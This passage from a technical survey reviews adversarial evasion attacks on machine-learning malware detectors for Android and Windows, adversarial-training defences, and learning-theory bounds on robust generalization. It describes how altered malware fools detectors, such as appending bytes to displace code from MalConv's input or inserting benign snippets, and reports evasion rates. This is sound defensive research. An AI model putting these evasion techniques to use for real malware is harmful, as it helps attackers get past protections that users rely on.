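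McFadden and colleagues then let the surrogate and target differ in type, features and training year, testing all 1,764 combinations. REPLICANT's mean evasion rate was 78.8%, compared with 65.2% for APG, 61.5% for AdvDroidZero, 56.6% for EvadeDroid and 59.4% for choosing snippets at random. AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid therefore did about as well as random selection when all the attacks had the same snippets. Much of their earlier success may have come from the changes they could make rather than how they chose among them. The comparison somewhat disadvantages these two attacks, because their designers assumed that the attacker could see the target's score.

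REPLICANT adapts to a detector automatically by training on a surrogate. A person who studied one detector closely might find weaknesses that this training misses, so REPLICANT's evasion rates are also lower bounds.

### When altered features match no working file

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an attack on real files must meet. The attacker must have the means to make each change. The altered file must keep its function, which they define as passing a chosen set of tests because whether two programs behave the same is undecidable in general. The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code before the detector sees the file. An attack that adds unused permissions to an Android app can meet the first two conditions and fail the last, because a defender can detect and discard those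 permissions.

Meeting these conditions brings in features that the attacker did not choose. Let x be the original feature vector and δ the change that the attacker wants. An altered file z′ that meets the conditions has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η stands for what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, an attacker who inserts a call to a system function may also have to insert the code that prepares its inputs, and this code has features of its own. They can push the score in either direction, and the attacker often can't compute them in advance.

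Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a file can have a working evasive version only if some permitted feature vector evades the classifier. The converse requires assuming that the attacker can turn every permitted vector into a working file, which is roughly true for images but rarely true for programs.

The theorem implies that a perfect search over feature vectors would give an upper bound on what an attacker can do with real files, provided the permitted vectors include every vector that a real altered file could have. An actual experiment can miss some evasive vectors and count others that match no working file, so its evasion rate may be too high or too low.

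Experiments of this kind still appear. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports that on its larger dataset the attack could be applied to at least about 70% of samples, and that 85% to 96% of the altered samples fooled the detector. The altered samples are sequences of function calls, and the paper acknowledges that turning one back into a program may be difficult, though possible in theory. This limitation also restricts which comparisons researchers can make. *PhantomCall* (2026) evaluates an attack on three Windows detectors and includes an earlier attack that outputs an altered graph of a program's control flow. The earlier attack could be tested only on the detector that reads such graphs, because MalConv, another of the detectors, needs the bytes of an actual program.

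### Checking that the altered file still works

Even when an attack produces real files, many of them may be broken. Scano and colleagues reviewed earlier Android attacks and found that researchers had often checked only that an altered app could be built and installed, or that it started without crashing. Malicious code often runs invisibly in the background, so an app can pass these checks even after losing its malicious behaviour.

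To check that apps still worked after the DroidBreaker attack, the researchers ran the original and altered versions of each app on a real phone for four minutes each. One program worked through the screens in a fixed order while another recorded calls to security-relevant system functions. An altered app passed if it had no fatal error, ran none of the inserted system calls, and called every monitored function that the original had called. Of 50 altered apps, 46 passed. This is good evidence that most of the apps still worked, although a four-minute run cannot reveal behaviour that begins after an hour or waits for a command from a server.

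Scano and colleagues applied the same check to AdvDroidZero. On average, 66 of 100 altered apps built and installed successfully. In a sample of 50, 42 ran without logged errors and only 28 kept the original's behaviour. AdvDroidZero's evasion rate against Drebin was 84% on the older collection. Scano and colleagues estimated that it fell to 48% when they counted only working apps. DroidBreaker's rate fell from 94% to 86%.

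These corrected figures are rough because Scano and colleagues multiplied the evasion rate by the average share of working apps, which assumes that evasive apps are as likely to work as the rest. If 84% of a set of apps evade a detector and 56% work, anywhere from 40% to 56% could do both. The 56% is also uncertain, because with a sample of 50 the true share could plausibly lie between about 41% and 70%.

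The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues did worse in the retest. In the original experiment, they used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and attacked Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly over the features. They inserted code from benign apps behind conditions that are always false when the app runs but hard for an analysis tool to resolve. They reported an evasion rate of 100% among the apps that their software altered without an error, and they checked the results by installing and running the apps on an emulator.

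Scano and colleagues ran the published code on 100 apps for each detector. The code built four altered apps for Drebin and none for Sec-SVM. They traced the failures to an incompatibility between two parts of the software. After they repaired it, the attack succeeded on every app, but none of the 50 apps they tested would run. After a second repair all 50 ran, but only 32 (according to the paper's table) or 38 (according to its text) still behaved like the originals. Some of the failures may come from running old research software on a newer version of Android, so the retest doesn't show how many of the altered apps in the original experiment worked.

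In the retest, inserting code also changed more of Drebin's features than expected. The expected average was 5.0 features per app, but the finished apps differed from the originals in an average of 20.7, mostly because the software also imported code that the inserted code depended on.

These results also bear on REPLICANT, where McFadden and colleagues computed each snippet's effect on the features beforehand and ran the attacks on the resulting vectors. The snippets come from real apps, so the changes are realistic in principle, but results on finished files could differ because of side effects or broken apps. The comparison between search methods is probably more reliable than the 78.8% figure, since every method used the same snippets.

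Malware may behave differently each time it runs, so a difference in behaviour does not always mean that an attack broke the program. *Tarallo* (2025), which describes an attack on detectors that monitor behaviour, reports running each original and each altered program five times in a sandbox to account for this. The altered programs kept their function in 89% of cases, and natural variation may explain some of the remaining differences.

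### How the detector and the test files affect the result

Suciu and colleagues tested whether attack results from small research datasets would hold for a detector of the size that companies use. They compared three versions of MalConv, trained on about 8,600, 900,000 and 12.5 million files. Their single-step attack, which appended 10,000 bytes, succeeded on 1%, 33% and 71% of the malware respectively. A different attack, which appended the opening bytes of benign programs, succeeded less often as the training set grew, on 9%, 2% and 1%.

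A small dataset can therefore make a detector look safer or more vulnerable than a production model, depending on the attack. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model had memorised its training files, which would let particular benign sequences fool it but leave too little information in its gradient for a single-step attack. They also found a weakness in MalConv's design that more data doesn't fix. The model bases its label on at most 128 stretches of 500 bytes from anywhere in the file, so enough appended bytes can displace the original program from the calculation.

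The false-positive rate matters just as much, because raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms can only make evasion easier. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that before any attack its version of MalConv flagged 8.2% of benign files and its random forest flagged 11.6%. A product with such rates would give its users far too many false alarms. For two of its three detectors, *PhantomCall* uses thresholds that earlier researchers had set for fixed false-positive rates, so its results for those two correspond to known false-positive rates.

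Other papers summarise ordinary performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. McFadden and colleagues use it as their main measure. Two detectors with the same F1 score can have different false-positive rates. In a test on 100 malware apps and 900 benign ones, a detector that catches 80 malware apps and raises 20 false alarms has an F1 score of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 2.2%. One that catches 70 and raises 5 false alarms has the same F1 score but a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

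Evasion rates also depend on which files researchers count. They usually leave out malware that the detector misses without any attack. In Pierazzi and colleagues' test set of 5,952 malware apps, Drebin missed 622 and Sec-SVM missed 1,844 (31%). An attacker could have used those apps unchanged, so a low evasion rate among detected malware would have made Sec-SVM look better than it was.

McFadden and colleagues tested only on malware that all their detectors caught, and they show how much the choice of malware can change the evasion rate. In their main dataset, an app counted as malware if at least two antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, flagged it. When they required four engines, REPLICANT's mean evasion rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The stricter rule left clearer cases of malware, which more detectors caught and which were better training data for the attacker's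 surrogate. The rate fell to 70.0% when the malware came from the target's training year instead of the following year.

Files can also drop out during the attack. Salman and colleagues used an existing tool that rewrites machine instructions in equivalent forms or moves them elsewhere in the program, and they discarded files that the tool could not finish within three hours or 20 rounds. When the target was the random forest, only 1,148 of 3,362 malware files remained. The remaining files were unusual. Before the attack, the random forest flagged 46% of the remaining benign files, compared with 11.6% in the larger set. Counting discarded files as failed attacks would have lowered the evasion rate, though a more patient attacker might have succeeded on some of them.

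### Whether evasions transfer between detectors

An attacker without access to a product might build files that evade a surrogate and hope they also evade the product. Researchers call this transfer. It often works with images, but the early results for malware were poor. Suciu and colleagues used single-step attacks to get files past one version of MalConv, then tried those files on a version with the same design but different training data. At most two of 400 got through.

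Salman and colleagues tested whether malware altered to evade one detector also evades detectors that work differently. They altered 2,765 malware files to evade MalConv, then tested them on the random forest, which uses summary features of the file, and on ssdeep, which computes a fingerprint from many pieces of a file and looks for similar fingerprints in a database. MalConv's detection rate fell from 80% to 38%, but the random forest's fell only from 77% to 74% and ssdeep's from 100% to 97%. The ssdeep database already held the original of every test file, so its figures measure how well it recognises altered copies of known malware, not how well it detects new malware.

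Evasive malware can transfer between detectors more often than Salman and colleagues found. McFadden and colleagues submitted apps that REPLICANT had got past a surrogate, unchanged, to other Android detectors, and an average of 43.3% evaded detection. The detectors' feature sets overlap, so a change that affects one detector's features often affects another's, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. When the attacker instead used the trained search method and its 20 queries on each new target, the average rose to 78.8%. Transfer tests that reuse finished files can therefore seriously understate what an attacker could achieve with a little feedback from the target.

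Salman and colleagues concluded that a majority vote of several detectors can substantially reduce the threat, but their figures are mixed. On the 606 malware files that the tool could process for all three detectors, the vote caught 94% of the originals and 76% of the versions altered to evade MalConv. It caught only 54% of the versions altered to evade ssdeep, although the other two detectors did not do much worse on these files than on the originals. When ssdeep missed a file, the vote succeeded only if both of the others flagged it.

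None of these attacks targeted the three detectors' combined vote. An adaptive attacker would look for changes that fool any two of them. Salman and colleagues accept that this is possible but expect it to require larger changes, which a defender could learn to recognise. They found that a classifier trained to spot ssdeep-evading files identified the 20 most heavily altered ones perfectly but did little better than chance on the 20 least altered. They did not measure how often an adaptive attack would evade the combined detector.

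## Experiments that test a defence on attacks it was not trained on

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have repeatedly made malware detectors harder to evade in experiments. It combines two nested tasks. The inner task is to search, for each malware file in the training set, for the altered version that the current detector gets most wrong. The outer task is to adjust the detector so that it labels those altered versions malicious. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, wrote the combination as

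minimise over θ: the average over training files of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where S(x) contains every feature vector that the attacker can reach from x without breaking the malware. Benign files stay as they are, since an honest developer has no reason to disguise a program.

Each of the detector's 22,761 features records whether a Windows program uses a particular system function. The attacker may add functions but not remove any, so a program that uses 200 of them has 2^22,561 possible versions. Of these, the detector learns only from the few that the search finds.

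Training a detector against one attack can leave it open to a similar one. Suppose a toy detector adds up feature weights and labels a file malicious when the total is at least 1. A suspicious feature has weight +3, and two harmless-looking features, A and B, have weight −2.5 each. Adding A to malware that scores 3 lowers its score to 0.5, so the detector misses it. If the inner search always adds A, training will push A's weight towards zero and this attack will stop working, but adding B will still work. The training also causes false alarms, because a benign file that contains both the suspicious feature and A scored 0.5 before training and scores about 3 afterwards.

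### Three meanings of "unseen"

When a paper reports that a hardened detector resists unseen attacks, it may be describing any of three tests.

- New malware, same attack: the experimenter runs the training attack on malware that the defender did not train on.
- New search, same manipulations: the attacker may make the same changes as before but chooses among them differently. In the toy example, adding B was always allowed, but the training search never tried it.
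- New manipulations: the attacker can make changes that the defender left out of training altogether, perhaps because the defender didn't know that anyone could add B.

A defence can be tested on new malware, against a new search method, or against new manipulations. Each test checks for a different source of error, and a good result on one is little evidence about the others. Even when only the malware is new, the experimenter has to run the attack again on the hardened detector, because files altered to evade the original detector test only whether the hardened one has learned to recognise that kind of file.

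### Early results

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used the same attack before and after hardening their networks. They trained the networks on the Drebin collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious Android apps. The attack used the network's gradient to choose up to 20 entries to add to an app's manifest. To harden the networks, they trained them a little further on 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples.

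Grosse and colleagues retrained a network that had been trained with 30% malware in each batch. Retraining with 100 adversarial examples lowered the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but with 250 examples it rose to as much as 79%. The benefit at 100 is doubtful, because a table in their paper gives the undefended network's evasion rate as 63%. If that is the right baseline, retraining made the network slightly worse. Changes of this size may also be chance, since the same attack's success ranged from 56% to 84% among small networks that differed only in their share of training malware. Grosse and colleagues ran only one round of retraining and recommended repeating it with fresh adversarial examples each time.

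Al-Dujaili and colleagues did so at every training step. They used 38,000 Windows programs, half of them malware, and four search methods, all of which could add system functions. Two methods follow the gradient through fractional feature values and then round them to 0 or 1, one with a fixed cut-off and the other with a random one. The third can switch on several features at each step, and the fourth switches on one. The researchers hardened one detector with each method and another with the method of Grosse and colleagues, then ran all five attacks on every detector. The table gives the percentage of 3,800 test malware files labelled benign, including files the detector missed without any attack.

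| Trained on | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Several features | One feature | Grosse and colleagues | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 | 8.2 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 | 9.6 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 | 11.8 |
| Several features | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 | 8.2 |
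| One feature | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 | 9.1 |
| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 4.3 |

Each detector resisted the attack it was trained on. The one hardened against single-feature changes missed 7.9% of malware under that attack and at least 91.8% under every other, so a developer who tested it only on new malware would have been badly misled. But hardening against one attack can also protect against others. The detector trained with random rounding resisted three attacks it was not trained on, and the fourth succeeded on 35.0% of files instead of 99.7%.

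Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of malware vectors each detector was trained on. They estimated the number of distinct vectors relative to the number of original files. This ratio was 4.0 for random rounding and 1.0 for the single-feature search, which had therefore added almost no new vectors. The ratio tracks robustness only roughly, since fixed rounding had a higher ratio than the method of Grosse and colleagues (2.6 against 1.6) but a much poorer worst result.

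The most robust detector also had the highest false-positive rate, flagging 11.8% of benign programs, so some of its advantage may come from labelling more files malicious. Setting every detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate before the attacks would have shown how much of the advantage came from this.

A year later, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) also tested new manipulations in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*. They hardened a detector with the fixed-rounding search and ran twelve attacks on it. Their results for defences appear to come from only 398 Android apps, described by 330 permissions, which leaves about 50 malware apps for testing. Hardening cut the success rate of an attack that adds one well-chosen permission at a time from 100% to 27.5%. The success rate of MalGAN, which trains a neural network to generate the additions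 and typically makes far more of them, fell only from 77.1% to 62.5%.

Two of the attacks only removed permissions, which the training search never did. Both succeeded on 100% of the apps before and after hardening. Podschwadt and Takabi warn that removing permissions takes far more effort than adding them, because the malware author has to find another way to do the same harm. They also altered only feature vectors. The result is still a clear case of a defence that protected only against the kinds of manipulation used in training.

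A weak search for attacks can make a detector look more robust than it is. In the same paper, attacks that could both add and remove permissions evaded the hardened detector on only 25.5% of apps. An attacker with both options can always choose only to remove permissions, so a competent search would have reached 100%.

Training on many attacks at once is a natural remedy. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, trained Android malware detectors on a "mixture of attacks" that combines several search methods and several manipulation sets. They tested the hardened detectors against 26 attacks on two datasets and found that they were much more robust against many of them. Combining several networks improved robustness further if the individual networks were already robust enough. Attacks that also combined methods could still evade the hardened detectors effectively.

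In all these experiments the same researchers chose both the defence and the attacks. Li and colleagues won the AICS 2019 challenge, where the organizers chose the attacks, with a defence they had built without knowing how the malware had been altered. They therefore could not have fitted it to the test, and their win is evidence that a defence can help against an attack its designers did not foresee. But first place means only that the defence did better than the other entries, and many altered files may still have got through. The contest was also not an adaptive test, because the organizers did not design their attack around the winning defence.

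### Training on changes that real files allow

An inner search that works on feature vectors can produce vectors that no working file has. Whether training on them still helps against real attacks seems to depend on the detector. Tong, Li and colleagues studied malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2019). Feature-space training worked well for detectors that use a document's content and less well for detectors that use its structure. Results improved for both when the search took account of conserved features, which an attacker cannot change without destroying the malicious function. Detectors trained this way also resisted a range of real attacks better than detectors hardened against one real attack.

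*On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) reports a less encouraging result for malware. Across several tasks, unrealistic examples sometimes hardened a model as well as realistic ones and sometimes helped little. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that realistic attacks can harden a model much more effectively where features and files are far apart, and tests the idea on a model used in a commercial antivirus product.

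That model takes as input reports of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files and registry keys it touched, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues determined that an attacker could add entries of any type and replace any except system functions, but could not remove any. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to choose the changes. In each of 15 rounds, the agent attacked the current detector, and the researchers retrained the detector on the original and altered reports.

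Testing on altered reports from the same trained attacker would have been too easy, so the final test used a new attacker, trained from scratch against the finished detector, and files held out from training. With up to 1,000 changes per report, the evasion rate was 73.8% for the original detector, 72.2% after ordinary gradient-based adversarial training and 0.0% after the new training. With 2,000 changes, the figures were 80.2%, 71.8% and 1.6%. Accuracy on unaltered files stayed at about 99%.

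This is among the best results reported for adversarial training on malware, and it is more convincing because the attacker was freshly trained. But the test was narrow. The malware came from three families, so the held-out files were probably close relatives of the training files, and the new attacker had the same design as the old one and could make the same changes. The researchers edited reports rather than programs, because running every altered program would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours, and they used only a handful of executions to check that the edits were feasible.

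Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove a theorem that they describe as a guarantee. It states that a detector withstands a share p of attacks exactly when the best possible attack policy succeeds on the remaining 1 − p. This is true almost by definition. If a trained attacker fails on every attempt, it follows that p = 1 only if no better policy exists, and training cannot confirm that.

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors that read raw bytes, with mixed but mostly favourable results. Training on randomly altered programs did not stop strong attacks. Training on low-effort versions of an attack usually helped against the full version, which is useful because producing full-strength altered programs for every training step is slow. Training on some types of attack also raised robustness to other types.

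### A new search, then new snippets

McFadden and colleagues also ran the most complete recent test of hardening, using the same seven Android detectors and benign code snippets from their comparison of attacks. They hardened each detector separately with their own REPLICANT attack and with APG, which greedily picks the snippet that lowers the detector's score most. Both attacks had full access to the detector. After 15 rounds of training, they tested every hardened detector against both attacks.

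Detectors trained on APG had a mean evasion rate of 35.6% under APG and 62.4% under REPLICANT. The difference was clearest for the random forest, which 7.8% of malware evaded under APG and 77.4% under REPLICANT, although both attacks had the same snippets available. APG still succeeded on every file against the linear classifier trained on it.

Detectors trained on REPLICANT had mean evasion rates of 9.9% under REPLICANT and 16.3% under APG, so most of the robustness carried over to the attack they had not trained on. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of examples that REPLICANT produces while it is still learning, whereas APG keeps returning to a small set of snippets. A search that finds more varied examples may also find more of them, and either the variety or the number could help. Robustness carried over less well for one neural network, HCC, which had evasion rates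 of 18.2% under REPLICANT and 51.2% under APG.

Such differences between detectors fit the argument of Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024). They conclude that whether adversarial training works depends on the data, the features, the type of classifier, the training settings and the realism of the attack used in the test.

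McFadden and colleagues also tested new manipulations. They gave the defender and the attacker the same half of the snippets, hardened the detectors, and then gave the attacker the other half in steps of 10% of the full list. Against detectors trained on REPLICANT, the REPLICANT attack succeeded on 8.7% of malware with the shared half and 91.3% with the full list. For detectors trained on APG, the rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

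In the earlier experiment, detectors that had trained on the full list held the same attack to 9.9%, so training can counter the extra snippets. The difference between 9.9% and 91.3% therefore comes mainly from whether the defender had included those snippets in training. Detectors trained on only part of the list had probably learned to discount the benign-looking features that the known snippets add, like A in the toy example, and the new snippets added different ones.

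This was also a fairly easy test of new manipulations, because every held-back change was another snippet of benign code, inserted in the same way as those used in training. Encrypting part of the app or moving its malicious code elsewhere would differ much more from the training changes.

### Malware from later years

A hardened detector also meets malware written after it was trained. Adversarial training seems to help only slightly with this new malware, which may not resemble the altered old malware used in training. In McFadden and colleagues' tests over three years, hardening with REPLICANT raised the average F1 score from 26.7% to 29.5%, both very low. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on detecting emerging malware campaigns, reports that existing attack methods fail to generate samples diverse and representative enough to serve as extra training data. The methods it tested included gradient-based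 attacks on Windows programs and GAMMA, which uses a genetic algorithm.

Defenders usually cope with drift by updating the detector. McFadden and colleagues simulated this by adding 400 newly labelled apps that the detector was unsure about to the training data each month. Updating raised the average F1 score of ordinary detectors to 49.8%. But when they updated hardened detectors with ordinary files alone, the average evasion rate under REPLICANT rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update reduced the evasion rate to 0.6% and kept the F1 score at 49.0%.

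The very low evasion rates may overstate robustness, because the attackers kept the policies they had learned in the original training period and did not adapt to changes in the detector. When the researchers trained REPLICANT directly against the hardened detectors, it succeeded on 9.9% of malware rather than 0.1%. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary updates can reduce robustness, but weaker evidence of how much robustness the combined method would keep against an attacker who also updates.

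### Which findings recur

The table compares the main tests. The last column gives the hardened detector's false-positive rate, or whatever other measure of performance on unaltered files the paper reports.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | What was new | Evasion rate | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 100 examples from a gradient attack | Same attack, run again | No new search or manipulations | 67% | Not given |
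| Al-Dujaili and colleagues | Random rounding | Method of Grosse and colleagues | Search | 35.0% | 11.8% false positives |
| Al-Dujaili and colleagues | One feature per step | Fixed rounding | Search | 99.5% | 9.1% false positives |
| Podschwadt and Takabi | Added permissions | Removed permissions | Manipulations | 100% | Not given |
| Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | Learned attacker | Newly trained attacker | Malware and training run | 0.0–1.6% | 99.1% accuracy |
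| McFadden and colleagues | APG | REPLICANT | Search and later malware | 62.4% | F1 77.3% |
| McFadden and colleagues | REPLICANT | APG | Search and later malware | 16.3% | F1 74.8% |
| McFadden and colleagues | REPLICANT, half the snippets | REPLICANT, all snippets | Manipulations and later malware | 91.3% | Not given |

The best-supported finding is that a detector can resist the attack it was trained on and still fail against a different search over the same changes. Studies of Windows programs in 2018 and Android apps in 2019 and 2026 found this with different features and kinds of classifier. The 2018 and 2026 studies also support training with a varied search, although HCC and the detector trained with fixed rounding show that variety alone doesn't determine whether a detector resists other attacks.

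The evidence on new manipulations supports the same conclusion but is much more limited. One experiment used about 50 malware apps and changes that might have broken the programs. The other was large and careful, with ten repetitions and two training periods, but it used one Android dataset and computed the snippets' effects on feature vectors. The direction of the result is easy to explain and would probably hold elsewhere, but the size of the rise, from 8.7% to 91.3%, is specific to that collection of apps and snippets. A detector that uses other features might degrade much less, or fail completely sooner.

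The near-perfect result of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also comes from one dataset and one model. It is consistent with the failures, because the new attacker used only changes that the defender had listed. Together with McFadden and colleagues' 9.9%, it suggests that adversarial training can work well when the defender lists the right changes and searches them widely.

The effect of hardening on false alarms is less clear. McFadden and colleagues found that training on REPLICANT lowered the mean F1 score in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%, and training on APG lowered it to 77.3%. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms, so these scores don't show how much of the drop came from benign apps. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes a training method that accounts for the detection threshold. The researchers ran MalGuise, an attack that produces real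 Windows programs, at three false-positive rates and trained on the successful files from all three.

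## Learning theory on when robustness carries over to new examples

In their 2021 survey, Li and colleagues found no theory showing that a defence which works on its training files also works on other altered files. Learning theory does include such guarantees for new malware when the manipulations stay the same, but they are usually too weak to use with a realistic detector. Theorists have also proved that no amount of training data is enough by itself against manipulations that the defender has not listed.

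### A bound for a finite list of detectors

Suppose a defender fixes a finite list H of candidate detectors before looking at any data, then draws n malware files z₁, …, zₙ independently from a population P. Let M̂ be the manipulations that the defender knows about. For each detector h in H and each file z, write

ℓ(h, z) = 1 if h labels some file in M̂(z) benign, and 0 otherwise

The training robust risk R̂(h) is the average of ℓ(h, zᵢ) over the n training files. The true robust risk R(h) is the probability that ℓ(h, z) = 1 for a new file z drawn from P. The two are probably close, whichever detector the defender ends up choosing:

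1. Take a single detector h. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. Here it gives P[ |R̂(h) − R(h)| > t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).
2. The defender chooses h after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every detector on the list at once. The chance that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2|H| exp(−2nt²).
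3. Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for t gives t = sqrt( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true and training robust risks differ by at most t for every detector on the list. With |H| = 1,000,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.94 percentage points. If 2% of the training malware has a version that evades the chosen detector, the defender can be 95% confident that less than 3% of the malware population does.

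The margin grows slowly with the number of candidate detectors. It would be 0.43 points for a single detector and about twice that for a million. The margin does not depend on the number of possible manipulations. A program in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' experiments could have 2^22,561 versions, but it counts once, as a file that either has an evasive version or doesn't. The same argument applied to benign files bounds the false-positive rate.

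Real detectors come from much longer lists. The malware detector in *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a defence with its own theorems, is a small neural network with 10,000 input features and two hidden layers of 200 units. It has about two million weights, and at 32 bits per weight there are about 2 to the power of 65 million such networks. To get a margin of one percentage point, the defender would need about 226 billion independent malware files, roughly 2,000 times the 109 million that Kaspersky reported detecting in 2022. Even a linear detector with 10,000 weights would need about 1.1 billion. The bound is very pessimistic, since in practice networks often do well on new files after training on far fewer, but it still gives no guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

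### What the bound assumes

The bound requires the files to be independent draws from one distribution. If 100,000 files come from a few families and carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the margin in the example rises from 0.94 points to 9.4. The bound doesn't cover next year's malware if malware changes over time, or attackers who go outside M̂.

The hardest condition to meet is knowing ℓ exactly, which requires a worst-case search of M̂(z) for every training file. Adversarial training instead runs an attack, which can miss evasive versions. Suppose the attack finds evasive versions of 1% of the training files when 30% of them have one. The bound then guarantees that the true robust risk is near 30%, but the defender has measured only the 1%.

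A weaker result holds without exact search. The same derivation works if ℓ is replaced with a loss that equals 1 when one particular attack, fixed in advance, gets the file past h. So when the detector comes from a small set of candidates, resistance to that attack carries over from the training files to new ones. The set of possible deep networks is too large for this result to help. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) states that no formal guarantee was known for adversarial training, even against the specific attack used in training.

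A defender can avoid the penalty for a long list by holding back some files from training. After training there is only one detector to test, and with 10,000 independent held-out files the margin is about 1.4 points. If the defender saves 50 versions of the network during training and uses the held-out files to pick the best, the list has 50 entries and the margin is about 1.9 points. Held-out files make the sampling error manageable for any detector, however complex, but the result bounds robust risk only if the search is exact.

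### Richer classes of detectors

Linear detectors with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so the bound above doesn't apply to them directly. The richness of such a class can be measured by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of files that its detectors can label in every possible way. Linear detectors on d features have VC dimension d + 1. If nobody alters the files, a class is learnable from enough independent examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

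Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extended this measure to attacks. They replace each detector with a corrupted version that counts as wrong on every file the attacker could push to the other label. The richness of the corrupted class is the adversarial VC dimension, v. They prove that the defender can come within ε of the best robust risk in the class, with probability 1 − δ, from a number of examples of at most

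C · ( v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

where C is a constant. As before, this assumes that the defender can minimise the worst-case training error exactly.

For linear detectors, Cullina and colleagues show that v is still d + 1 when the attacker can shift the feature vector by a bounded amount in any direction. Malware doesn't fit this description, because an attacker can often add a feature but not remove it. It is easy to check that case separately, though. If the attacker may add any features, the best attack on a linear detector adds every feature with a negative weight. The score falls to

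(the sum of the positive weights of features already present) + (the sum of all the negative weights)

The second sum is the same for every file, so under attack the detector behaves like another linear detector with a higher threshold, and the class is no richer than before.

Other classes can become much richer under attack. Cullina and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension 1 whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily large. A malware version would be a class with one detector for each possible file, where each detector labels only that file, its blind spot, benign. No detector misses more than one unaltered file, so the VC dimension is 1. But an attacker may be able to turn many different malware files into the same blind spot, and which files can be turned into it may differ from one blind spot to another. If every group of malware files has a blind spot that only its members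 can be turned into, the class produces every pattern of robust errors.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that classes with finite VC dimension are still robustly learnable, though sometimes not by a proper learning rule, which must return a detector from the class. They built a class with VC dimension at most 1 for which every proper rule fails, even with unlimited data, although the class contains a perfectly robust detector. The usual method, minimising the worst-case training error, is a proper rule, so it fails for this class even if it finds the exact minimum.

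A simpler class from the same paper shows how an improper rule can succeed. It is built on m malware files that share no altered versions. For each subset of these files, the class contains a detector that labels all m original files correctly but misses one altered version of each file in the subset. No two detectors miss the same altered version, so a majority vote of any three different detectors is right about every version, even though most detectors in the class miss some. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper rule learns robustly for any class with finite VC dimension and any manipulation set, though the number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. Their result is a reason to consider votes of several detectors, but it does not show that an ordinary ensemble of neural networks is robust.

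These results hold for any distribution of files. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) studies particular distributions and shows that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In its main case, each class forms a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy needs at least on the order of √d / log d examples, whatever the type of classifier. Going from 100 features to 10,000 raises this lower bound about fivefold.

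Schmidt and colleagues also studied features with two possible values, as in Drebin. In that setting, only linear classifiers need the extra training data, because a nonlinear one can round each slightly shifted value back to the original. Rounding is of little use in malware detection, since an attacker who adds a permission changes a 0 all the way to a 1, which rounding cannot undo.

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2019) showed that attacks also make generalization harder to guarantee for linear classifiers. It measured the richness of a class of classifiers by how well the class can fit random labels. An attacker who can shift each of d features by ε can lower a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When the squared weights add up to 1, this sum can be as large as √d, or 100 for 10,000 features. Yin and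 colleagues proved that their generalization bound must grow with d unless the defender limits the sum of the absolute weights. This is consistent with Cullina and colleagues' result, because the VC dimension of linear detectors grows with d even without an attacker.

### Robust overfitting

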